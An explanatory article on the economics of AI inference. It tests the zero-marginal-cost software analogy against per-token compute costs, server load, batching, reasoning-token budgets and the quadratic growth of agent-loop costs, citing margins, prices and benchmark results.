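# Inference costs and the zero-marginal-cost software analogy in AI forecasts

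## Zero marginal cost and the economics of ordinary software

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a page of code. Each run uses computing capacity ("compute") that somebody has to pay for. By contrast, a company that has written a spreadsheet program can supply it to one more customer for almost nothing, and investors and economists have long thought about software this way. AI also reaches users through websites and apps, and many forecasts of its revenue, spread and effect on research treat it as the same kind of software, usually without saying so.

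Judging that assumption requires looking carefully at software as well as AI, because software companies' costs have never quite matched the analogy.

### Fixed, marginal and average cost

A fixed cost, such as the cost of writing a program, stays the same however much a firm supplies. Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit, here one more user. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product.

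Suppose a program costs $1 million to write. Each user pays $20 a year and costs the firm $1 a year in server time and support.

| | 1,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the program | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of delivery | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average cost per user | $1,001 | $2 |
| Revenue | $20,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Gross margin | 95% | 95% |
| First-year result | $981,000 loss | $18,000,000 profit |

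Average cost falls sharply with more users, while marginal cost stays at $1. Gross margin excludes the cost of writing the program, so it is 95% in both columns, even though the smaller business has lost nearly everything it spent. The firm breaks even at about 52,600 users, after which $19 of every $20 in revenue is profit.

Now suppose each user costs $12 instead of $1. The gross margin falls to 40%, the firm needs 125,000 users to break even, and a million users bring in $7 million of profit instead of $18 million. But if customers would pay $60 for the same product, the gross margin would be 80% even at a cost of $12 per user. A high gross margin is therefore weak evidence of a low marginal cost, since customers may just be willing to pay a lot.

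### Where the idea comes from

*Information Rules* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999), a business strategy guide by two economists, gave the idea its usual form. It describes information goods, meaning anything a computer can store as a stream of bits, as "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce". Most of the money goes into the first copy, and the producer cannot recover it if the product fails. Further copies cost a roughly constant amount each, and there are "no natural capacity limits" on how many can be made.

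*High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, a 2001 survey by Varian, contrasts information goods with physical products. Makers of physical products rarely have the fixed cost and zero marginal cost that textbooks often assume, because nearly every production process runs into a capacity limit. For information goods, Varian wrote, this cost structure is "the baseline case". Varian considered computer chips close to it too, since a fabrication plant costs billions of dollars and the next chip only a few. However, a company that buys chips to run AI pays the chipmaker's price, not the chipmaker's marginal cost.

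The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point to the court in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. In a statement quoted in Stanford University's *Increasing Returns to Scale in the Software Industry*, he said that virtually all of software's costs are in its design and that its marginal costs are "virtually zero".

Low marginal cost does not guarantee profit, and some of the best-known cases in this literature are about sellers who lost money. The book's chapter on pricing, *Pricing Information*, opens with the Encyclopedia Britannica, whose printed set cost $1,600 when Microsoft began selling its Encarta encyclopedia on CD for $49.95. According to lecture slides with the same title, *Pricing Information* (1998), Britannica's sales fell 83% between 1990 and 1996. The slides also describe how the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disc of New York listings in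 1986. Rivals then entered the market using labor at $3.50 a day, prices dropped to about $200, and competition pushed them down to marginal cost. According to the slides, markets with such costs last only if they have a dominant seller or if sellers offer products different enough that customers do not simply buy the cheapest.

Rifkin (2014), in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society*, expected what happened to directories to happen to much of the economy. Competition rewards firms for cutting marginal cost, and Rifkin argued that technology would soon bring it close to zero beyond information goods, in energy, 3D-printed products and online courses. The "Internet of Things", billions of sensors on production lines, power grids, vehicles and homes, would make this possible. Rifkin predicted that many goods would become nearly free and that capitalism would survive in a smaller role. According to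 strategy+business' *The End of Work Revisited*, Rifkin also applied the argument to human labor, expecting productivity to rise while employment fell. AI forecasts take a similar step when they treat a model as a worker that anyone can copy.

The Cato Institute's review, *Clumsy Case Against Markets*, argued that Rifkin overstated how common near-zero marginal costs are, and that technology was extending the range of markets. Varian's remark about capacity supports the first point, because a power grid or a 3D printer has limits that a file does not.

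Shapiro and Varian agree with Rifkin that some goods have a marginal cost near zero, but they disagree about prices. Varian presumed that the price of such goods would usually stay above marginal cost, and much of the strategy literature is advice on keeping it there. Rifkin expected prices to follow marginal cost down. A forecast of very large AI profits requires prices to stay above marginal cost, while a forecast of nearly free AI labor requires them to fall with it. It is hard to see how both could happen for the same product at the same time.

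### Three premises

Applied to AI, the analogy contains three separate claims, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

The cost premise, which is Arrow's claim about software, is that one more use costs almost nothing. Taken alone, it may matter less than its fame suggests. Goldfarb and Tucker (2017), in *Digital Economics*, a review of research on digital markets, point out that simple economic models with zero marginal cost are "not so different" from models with a positive one. In both, customers buy less as the price rises, and the seller sets the price where the revenue from one more sale just covers its cost. The effect of a marginal cost depends on its size relative to the price, so a cost of a few cents instead of zero changes little when the price is much higher.

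The capacity premise is that one person's use takes no capacity from another's. Economists call such goods non-rival, and Goldfarb and Tucker regard this property as the more important break with physical goods. They compare such goods to fire, since one person can light a fire from another's without making the first any smaller. Early writers on the internet worried about capacity and proposed charging for network congestion, but Goldfarb and Tucker note that congestion did not become a problem in practice.

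*Network Effects and the Microsoft Case* uses the term "instant scalability" for a software firm's ability to raise output very quickly without the extra costs that a sudden increase usually brings. It attributes this ability to the fact that the equipment for copying software is not specialized. The paper distinguishes instant scalability from cheap reproduction. This distinction matters for AI because a product with a low marginal cost can still be slow to expand if making more of it requires special machines that take time to build.

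The full-product premise is that every user can have the complete product at no extra cost. It gets less attention than the other two premises, but the literature on pricing depends on it. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* defines information goods as goods whose variable costs do not change with quality. Software companies sell cheaper versions with features missing so that they can charge different customers different prices. Varian gives the example of Yahoo, which showed stock prices for free after a twenty-minute delay and charged $9.95 a month for current ones. The delay saved Yahoo almost nothing. Varian adds that the worse version can even cost more to produce, because someone has to degrade it.

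### What hosted software costs to deliver

Software on a disc came close to meeting all three premises. O'Reilly's *Gross Margins* gives gross margins for fiscal 2000 and 2001 of 88% and 86% for Microsoft, and 71% and 74% for the database company Oracle. It attributes the gap to competition, since practically every personal computer came with Windows, while Oracle had several rivals.

Hosted software, or software as a service (SaaS), never met the premises exactly. The vendor runs the program on servers that customers reach over the internet, so every customer uses some processor time and storage. The vendor needs another server after adding enough customers, and a customer with a huge database costs more to serve than one with a small database. The analogy still worked because each user's load is usually small and vendors can rent general-purpose servers at short notice.

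Company accounts give a rough measure of how far the marginal cost of software is from zero. In January 2026, the venture investor Tunguz compiled figures for 69 listed companies that sell software to businesses. Their median gross margin was 76.1%, and the middle half of the sample lay between 68.7% and 81.2%. *Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide* (Hernandez, 2025), from the data firm PitchBook, covers 102 companies and gives a median of nearly 77% for 2025, up from the low 70s a few years before. At these medians, delivering the software costs about a quarter of revenue.

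Computing is a small part of that quarter. The lender SaaS Capital surveyed more than 1,000 private software companies, and SaaS Capital's *2026 Spending Benchmarks for Private B2B SaaS Companies* (2026) gives the median share of annual recurring revenue that they spend on each item:

| Delivery cost | Share of recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| Customer support and customer success | 9% |
| Hosting | 5% |
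| Professional services, such as installation | 5% |
| DevOps (the engineers who keep the service running) | 4% |
| Other delivery costs | 3% |

Medians of separate items do not add up exactly, but these sum to 26%, in line with the listed companies. Most of that appears to be spending on staff. Hosting, the item most like inference, is about a fifth of the total.

These accounts probably overstate marginal cost. They count engineers' pay as a delivery cost, even though a firm does not hire another engineer for each new customer. For ordinary software, serving one more user likely costs well below a quarter of what that user pays.

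Salesforce, a large seller of software for managing customer relations, reported revenue of $11.1 billion and delivery costs of $2.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, a gross margin of 77% (Salesforce, 2026). Subscriptions had a gross margin of about 82%, while professional services cost more to provide than they brought in. Over the year, the cost of delivering subscriptions grew by 21% and subscription revenue by 14%. Delivery costs therefore rose as sales grew, but new products and acquisitions can contribute to such increases, so the comparison does not isolate the cost of an extra user.

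A high gross margin does not guarantee a high profit. The median company in Tunguz's sample had a net margin of about minus 1%, because sales and development costs used up the whole gross margin. Hernandez reports a higher median of 19.8% for 2025, on a measure that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. At Salesforce, sales and marketing alone cost $3.8 billion in the quarter, well over the entire cost of delivery.

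Tunguz compares these companies with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which must build computing capacity before renting it out. Despite its capacity limits, AWS had operating margins between 25% and 38% from 2015 to 2025, higher than those of the typical software company. A forecaster therefore cannot conclude from high inference costs alone that selling inference will be unprofitable.

### Training, inference and tokens in a forecast

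A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Training adjusts the weights, using a great deal of text, until the continuations are good. It is a fixed cost, like writing a program, because the developer pays the same amount however many people use the model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of AI prices, puts this cost between $1 million and $400 million per model. Inference uses the finished weights to answer a user. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are units of text often a few characters long. Producing each token takes compute, and providers commonly bill by the token.

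A model's weights are fully an information good in Shapiro and Varian's sense, because they are a file that is cheap to copy. But running the model takes chips, which copying the file does not produce. Du therefore treats the token as a different kind of good from an e-book or a software license. Nobody can store a token's worth of inference for later or resell it. Its marginal cost depends on chips, memory and energy, and although that cost falls when a provider serves many users together, the supply of hardware sets a hard limit. Du still groups tokens partly with infrastructure services that have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, so tokens differ from software in degree.

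A forecaster who assumes near-zero marginal cost multiplies users by price, subtracts a fixed budget for research and training, and treats nearly all the rest as profit. In the earlier example, each extra customer adds $19 to profit if delivery costs $1, but $8 if it costs $12. The higher delivery cost may be closer to the case of AI, whose sellers have generally had lower gross margins than software companies.

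Forecasts of adoption rely on the capacity premise. If it holds, the spread of AI, like that of a phone app, depends only on how many people want it and how quickly they learn to use it. If instead one chip can serve only 50 people at once, 100 million simultaneous users need 2 million chips, along with buildings and electricity, and adoption can go no faster than construction.

The assumption that every copy is the full product matters most in forecasts that count copies. Some forecasts start from a single AI system that equals a skilled researcher, then assume unlimited copies, all working at full ability. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of copies depends on how much compute each one uses. Chips that can run a million copies at a lower level of performance can run only 10,000 at the level the forecast assumes, if that level takes a hundred times as much compute per copy.

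## What it costs to generate a token

The number of copies of a model that a set of chips can run, and the cost of running them, depend on the work the chips do for each token. Much of that work is moving data, and a server can spread this work across many users, so the same token can cost over twenty times as much on a quiet server as on a busy one. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026), an overview of the engineering research, concludes that a token has no fixed cost.

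### From a request to a cost

A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is already available. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it.

In both phases, a token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). Each token therefore takes about 74 billion operations.

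During decode, a chip can spend far longer fetching weights from memory than calculating with them. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The memory of an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-center chip, delivers at most 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

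Providers reduce this waste by batching, which means running many users' requests together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them for every request in the batch. In the simplest case that Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, considers, the chip time per token is the larger of two quantities:

- Reading: bytes of weights ÷ (memory bandwidth × batch size)
- Arithmetic: 2 × parameters ÷ operations per second

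The time spent reading the model's weights from memory falls per token as the batch grows, while the arithmetic time per token stays the same. On an H100, the two are equal at a batch of about 300 requests. Up to that size, adding a user costs almost nothing and doesn't slow the others, but each user beyond it needs additional chip time.

Mixture-of-experts models need more users to get the same saving. Aleph Alpha points out that different requests activate different parts of the model, so a large batch may require the chips to load nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters.

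Batching does not lower the cost per token of reading the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of it for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts the cache at 360 kilobytes per token of text. At a length of 100,000 tokens, that makes 36 gigabytes to read per user for each new token, compared with about 244 gigabytes of weights for the whole batch. With more than seven users, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. At a chip price of $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts this cost to about a sixth.

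Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens because the chip processes them in parallel. For short texts, Erdil estimates that chips use three to five times as much of their arithmetic capacity when reading the input (prefill) as when generating the output (decode). Input tokens should then cost about a third as much as output tokens, roughly the ratio in OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

### Why faster output costs more

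A provider can speed up an answer by using smaller batches or by splitting the model across more chips. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the weights, together they can read all the weights in an eighth of the time one chip would need. However, the chips must then exchange results several times in each layer of the model. Each exchange takes microseconds even when it carries very little data, and this delay grows with the number of chips.

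Erdil's model combines these limits. For a given AI model and type of chip, it calculates the time needed for arithmetic, memory reads and communication, then searches over batch sizes and numbers of chips for the fastest output at each cost per token. Erdil finds that every AI model has a maximum speed, whatever the customer pays. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the maximum is 122 tokens per second per request, using 48 H100s. Eight H100s produce 61 tokens per second per request at $1.31 per million tokens, which Erdil considers the better choice for typical customers.

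The maximum speed falls roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. For short texts, communication delays matter more than memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by 20% or less. For long texts, reading the attention cache becomes the main limit in most of the open models Erdil examined. Providers can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This can double the speed at the same cost per token.

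These results are theoretical. A simplified version of the model, which wasn't fitted to market data, came within a factor of two of the fastest speeds that providers using Nvidia chips offered in 2024. But to predict which speed providers would choose, Erdil had to set one number, the value customers place on speed, so that the results matched the market.

More recent measurements show the same trade-off. The following figures for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. They include prompt tokens as well as output tokens, and are based on what a large cloud company pays to own and run each chip, which is $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip.

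| Tokens per second for each user | H100: cost per million tokens | H100: simultaneous requests | GB200: cost per million tokens | GB200: simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | 95 | $0.082 | 1,554 |
| 77 | $1.45 | 31 | $0.091 | 588 |
| 100 | $2.18 | 16 | $0.11 | 333 |

Nearly doubling the speed makes tokens 3.7 times as expensive on the H100, but only about a third more expensive on the GB200. The GB200 system has fast links among 72 chips, so this difference fits Erdil's finding that communication between chips is a main limit on speed.

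### A busy chip and a quiet one

The cost of output follows from one division:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $3.92 per hour for renting an H100 on demand in early November 2026. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the output of Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100, using 512-token prompts and 256-token answers, at seven different request rates. The chip produced about 255 tokens per second at one request per second, and 6,238 tokens per second at its limit.

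- Low use: $3.92 ÷ 0.918 million tokens per hour = $4.27 per million
- High use: $3.92 ÷ 22.5 million tokens per hour = $0.17 per million

The chip, model and rent are the same in both cases. The table shows Patil's results at the $3.92 price and the time a typical user waited for the first token.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for first token |
|---|---|---|
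| 1 | $4.27 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $0.86 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.44 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.21 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.18 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.17 | 2.56 seconds |

Chip prices also vary, but by less. SemiAnalysis' ownership cost is $1.17 an hour. An index of actual rental transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and Patil used Microsoft's list price of $6.98. The highest figure is six times the lowest, while the load on the chip changed the cost per token by a factor of 24. Patil found that most public cost calculators nevertheless use only a model and a number of tokens as inputs.

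The lowest costs in the table are also hard to reach in practice, because at peak load the slowest 1% of requests waited several seconds for a first token. Patil therefore required 99% of requests to receive the first token within 0.3 seconds and each later one within 0.05 seconds. This raised the cost by 13% to 91% over the minimum across three models at two levels of numerical precision.

Load also determines whether a company saves money by running a model itself. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), needed two chips in Patil's tests. At one request per second and Microsoft's price, it cost $15.25 per million output tokens, slightly more than the $15 that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model. At five requests per second it cost $3.16. Patil switched off several common optimizations, so a well-tuned server would probably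 cost less at high load. At very low load the optimizations would help little, because most of the cost is rent for time when the chips are idle.

Large models can be cheap to run too if enough people use them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a heavily optimized system of 96 H100s that runs prefill and decode on separate machines. Each eight-chip machine processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. At $3.92 per chip-hour, that comes to $0.17 per million input tokens and $0.39 per million output tokens. The output cost is a little over twice the minimum for the small Llama model, although DeepSeek's model has more than four times as many active parameters.

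### Very long answers

An answer adds to its own attention cache as it grows, so later tokens take longer than earlier ones. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, measured this for answers of up to a million tokens. They describe the time to write an answer of L tokens, for a request running alone, as

time = cL + dL²

Here c is the time per token for reading the weights and other fixed work, and d reflects the growing cache. For a model with 7 billion parameters on four Nvidia A800 chips, c was 5.7 milliseconds and d was 5.65 billionths of a second. The two terms become equal at about a million tokens. An answer of that length took 1.8 times as long as a straight-line estimate from 131,000 tokens.

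This effect is small for most current uses. Reading the cache took about 0.5% of the time for a 5,000-token answer, which is longer than nearly all answers in ordinary chat, and 12% for a 131,000-token answer. The longer answer slightly exceeds the limit of 128,000 output tokens per request that Feng and colleagues report for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The cost of a long answer therefore comes mainly from the number of tokens in it.

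Long answers also raise the cost per token by making batching less effective. A server handling 64 simultaneous requests produced 42 times as many tokens per second as it did with a single request when answers were 2,000 tokens long, but only 22.5 times as many when they were 32,000 tokens long.

Feng and colleagues also give a break-even condition. A server covers its cost only if

tokens per second ≥ server cost per second ÷ price per token

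If a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour and customers pay $2 per million output tokens, the server has to produce about 2,200 tokens per second to break even. Feng and colleagues sent 1,000 requests to an eight-chip server at once, 11 of them for answers of about 128,000 tokens. The server finished the ordinary requests in 105 seconds, producing about 3,700 tokens per second. It then took about three hours to complete the 11 long answers, at about 130 tokens per second. At these prices, the whole run would have brought in less than $4 and cost about $48.

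The experiment probably exaggerates the loss, since no new requests arrived while it ran. A provider with steady traffic would add new requests, although the caches of the long answers would leave less memory for them. A provider would lose money even on a short request if it ran alone on a server. At a cost of $2 per chip-hour and a price of $2 per million tokens, the revenue from one token pays for 0.9 milliseconds of a four-chip server, but the model with 7 billion parameters needed 5.7 milliseconds per token.

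### DeepSeek's figures for one day

In early 2025 DeepSeek, a large provider, published figures for its own service that can be used to check this arithmetic. According to The Decoder, the company used an average of about 227 servers over 24 hours, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day. Each generated about 14,800 tokens per second during decode, so at that rent a million output tokens cost about $0.30. That is about a seventh of R1's price at the time, which was $2.19 according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

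If every token had sold at R1's prices, the day's revenue would have been $562,027. DeepSeek called this a profit margin of 545%, but that figure is profit divided by cost. As a share of revenue, the gross margin would have been about 85%, higher than that of most software companies. If the assumed rent were doubled, the margin would still be 69%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than this, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. Its V3 model cost customers less than R1, it gave discounts at night, and its website and app were free. The figures are therefore good evidence that a busy provider could produce tokens for much less than their list price, but weak evidence about profits.

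### Short-run and long-run marginal cost

All the costs so far are averages. In the short run, the number of chips is fixed, so the marginal cost of another token can be much lower or much higher than the average, depending on whether the provider has spare capacity. In the long run, the provider can add chips, buildings and power supply to meet a lasting rise in demand. Long-run marginal cost includes all of these, so it is closer to the average cost at the load the provider can sustain. That load is usually below the maximum, because providers need enough chips for their busiest hours.

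Three cases show how far the short-run cost of a token can differ from its average cost, and which of the software analogy's three premises fails in each.

Suppose a provider is already renting an H100 that sits mostly idle at night, and nighttime traffic rises from one request per second to ten. The rent stays the same, so the average cost falls from $4.27 to $0.44 per million tokens. If the chip uses an extra half kilowatt of power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the additional tokens cost less than a cent per million. Marginal cost is therefore close to zero when average cost is highest. All three premises hold here: another request costs almost nothing, takes no capacity from anyone, and could get a much longer answer for little more. This remains true in the long run if daytime traffic determines how many chips the provider needs.

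Generating a token has an opportunity cost when the provider has other work for the chip. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek moved chips to research and training at night, when fewer people used its service. Using one of those chips to answer a user at night would take time away from that work.

**A full data center.** When Patil doubled the rate from 100 to 200 requests per second, the chip's output did not increase. The accounting cost per token stayed the same, but the median wait for a first token rose from 2.6 to 3.7 seconds. When the chip is full, each additional request delays or displaces another, and its real cost is the value of the work it displaces. At DeepSeek's 2025 prices, a provider that turned away a paying R1 customer to serve someone else would have given up $2.19 per million output tokens, seven times what it cost to produce them. The capacity premise fails here, and the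 cost premise fails as a result. The full-product premise also fails, because a longer answer for one user leaves less capacity for the others.

More chips would solve the problem, but they can take months to arrive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Renters paid more for the same chip because other customers wanted it too. The market may have eased somewhat since then. In early November, Sarı found 30% of H100 listings marked as available, but only 15% of listings for the newer B200. Some of the other listings did not state whether they had stock.

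**An open-weight model on one's own computer.** The owner pays nothing for the weights and already has the machine, so the marginal cost is mainly electricity. This cost is low, but it can be higher than a data center's because a single user gets no benefit from batching. If the computer uses half a kilowatt at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and generates 50 tokens per second, electricity costs about $0.56 per million tokens. A busy H100 can generate a million tokens from a small model for $0.17, including rent. The owner could also rent out the computer's graphics card. Sarı gives a median price of $0.48 an hour for an RTX 4090, a home-computer card, but 57% of the listings were available, so an owner might not find a customer.

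When people run a model on their own computers, the software analogy's premise about capacity holds and its premise about cost nearly holds, but its premise that each user gets the full product fails. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Most people's computers can run only a much smaller model at a usable speed.

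## How reasoning and agent loops multiply the cost of a task

The cost of a task is the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of tokens varies far more. In Patil's tests, the load on the chip changed the cost of a token by a factor of 24. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), evaluators usually allow a model from 16,000 tokens for a hard medical question to 16 million for a software repair, a factor of 1,000.

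### Ways to spend more on one task

Reasoning models use more test-time compute, the compute a model uses while it works on a task, because they write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Providers bill this text as output. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives an example in which a reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the model it came from. At the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 500-token answer costs less than a cent. Adding 15,000 tokens of reasoning raises the cost to about 23 cents.

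Another method is to make several attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of m attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 30%, five attempts raise the chance of success to 83%, at five times the cost. This only helps if a person or program can tell which attempt was right, which is possible for code that comes with tests but not for an essay.

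Developers can also run several agents in parallel. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line, reads the result and acts again until the task ends. Clark (2026) reports in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 475* that Ord found a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, though in theory the group could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

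McFadyen and colleagues measured how much extra tokens help by giving six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual and letting them submit answers repeatedly. The gains below are averages over the six models.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
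| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains of about 12 points varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On the two software tests, the usual budgets are already so large that increasing them further added little. Increases from a smaller budget have a bigger effect, and *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two tests by about 25%.

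An ordinary user would probably gain less than the table suggests. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and solve rates on most tests were lower when they counted only the first or last one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each submission was correct, but 8.3 points when they did not.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

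Charts of test-time compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart might rise from 20% of problems solved at some starting budget to 50% at 10 times that budget and 80% at 100 times, a gain of 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord found about this slope for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a US high-school mathematics competition called AIME, and for several other models and tests.

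The equation of the line is score = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(budget), so

budget = 10^((score − 20) ÷ 30)

Each additional ten points therefore multiplies the budget by about 2.15. If the starting budget costs 10 cents, the costs are:

| Score | Multiple of starting budget | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | $0.10 |
| 30% | 2.2 | $0.22 |
| 40% | 4.6 | $0.46 |
| 50% | 10 | $1.00 |
| 60% | 22 | $2.15 |
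| 70% | 46 | $4.64 |
| 80% | 100 | $10.00 |

Raising the score from 20% to 30% costs an extra 12 cents per problem, while raising it from 70% to 80% costs an extra $5.36. A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis means cost rises exponentially with the score. On a linear cost axis, half of the gain would come in the first tenth of the chart, and the curve would then rise more and more slowly.

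Ord describes the straight part as the middle of an S-shaped curve, and on some tests the curve flattens before it reaches 80%. But on two simulated cyberattacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The extra points may still be worth their exponential cost, because the last problems a model solves are often the hardest, and customers may pay more for them.

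### How much of the progress came from inference

Reasoning models get their abilities from reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to correct answers. RL is a fixed cost, but Ord argues that its benefit comes mainly from teaching models to use longer outputs, which add to the cost of every task.

Ord (2025) compared reasoning models with the models they came from. The reasoning models did somewhat better at the same output length, which Ord credits to the training itself. The rest of the gain came from letting them write more, which Ord put at 82%, 63% and 92% of the total on three benchmarks. Ord estimates that the early RL added only about 1% to the cost of training, but that getting most of the headline results took about 30 times as much inference. Because each customer adds to the inference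 cost, having more customers doesn't spread it out.

Ord also compared the returns to RL and inference, using the chart that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. Data on the training of o1 and its successor o3 fit this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

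The same figures imply that a developer can use ten times as much RL in place of three times as many tokens. This can be a very good trade for a developer with many users, who pays once to lower the cost of every task, much as a software company would. The extra RL was also cheap while RL was a small part of training. Once RL costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap gains from RL were nearly over, and that inference was the main thing left to scale.

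*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, and Ord's slopes are based on few data points. Training methods have also improved. In one study of RL, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. It also expects the burden on users to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast.

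The 10,000-fold figure seems too uncertain to use in a forecast. Ord's claim about longer outputs is better supported, since Epoch AI agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs. But extra tokens do not explain all of the recent progress. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one of AISI's simulated attacks, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Part of this difference may be that GPT-4o could not make good use of such a long session. McFadyen and colleagues also found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve.

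Developers can trade training compute against inference compute, within limits. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to make up for it. Larger models have a particular advantage on long, hard tasks.

### The cost of an agent loop

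A language model does not remember earlier calls. At each step, the agent's software sends it the whole record so far, including the instructions, files, past actions and their results. Suppose the record starts at s tokens and each step adds k more. The model reads s tokens at step 1, s + k at step 2, and s + (n − 1)k at step n. Over n steps, this adds up to

tokens read = n·s + k·n(n − 1)/2

With s = 10,000, k = 2,000 and n = 50, the total is 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million tokens. At the last step the record is 108,000 tokens long, so the model has processed each token about 27 times on average. Doubling the steps to 100 raises the total to 10.9 million, because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

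Providers can avoid most of this work by keeping the attention cache from one step to the next, so that the model processes only the new tokens. They commonly charge less for cached tokens. Suppose new input costs $3 per million tokens, cached input $0.30 and output $15, and the model writes half of the tokens added at each step. Without caching, the 50-step run costs $8.85 for input and $0.75 for output, or $9.60 in total. With caching, 108,000 of the input tokens are new and 2.84 million are cached, so input costs $1.18 and the whole run costs $1.93.

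Caching cuts the bill by 80% in this example, but long runs still cost disproportionately more. Doubling the number of steps to 100 multiplies the cached bill by 2.8, to $5.33. The provider must still store the cache between steps and read it for every new token, so the cached price reflects a real cost.

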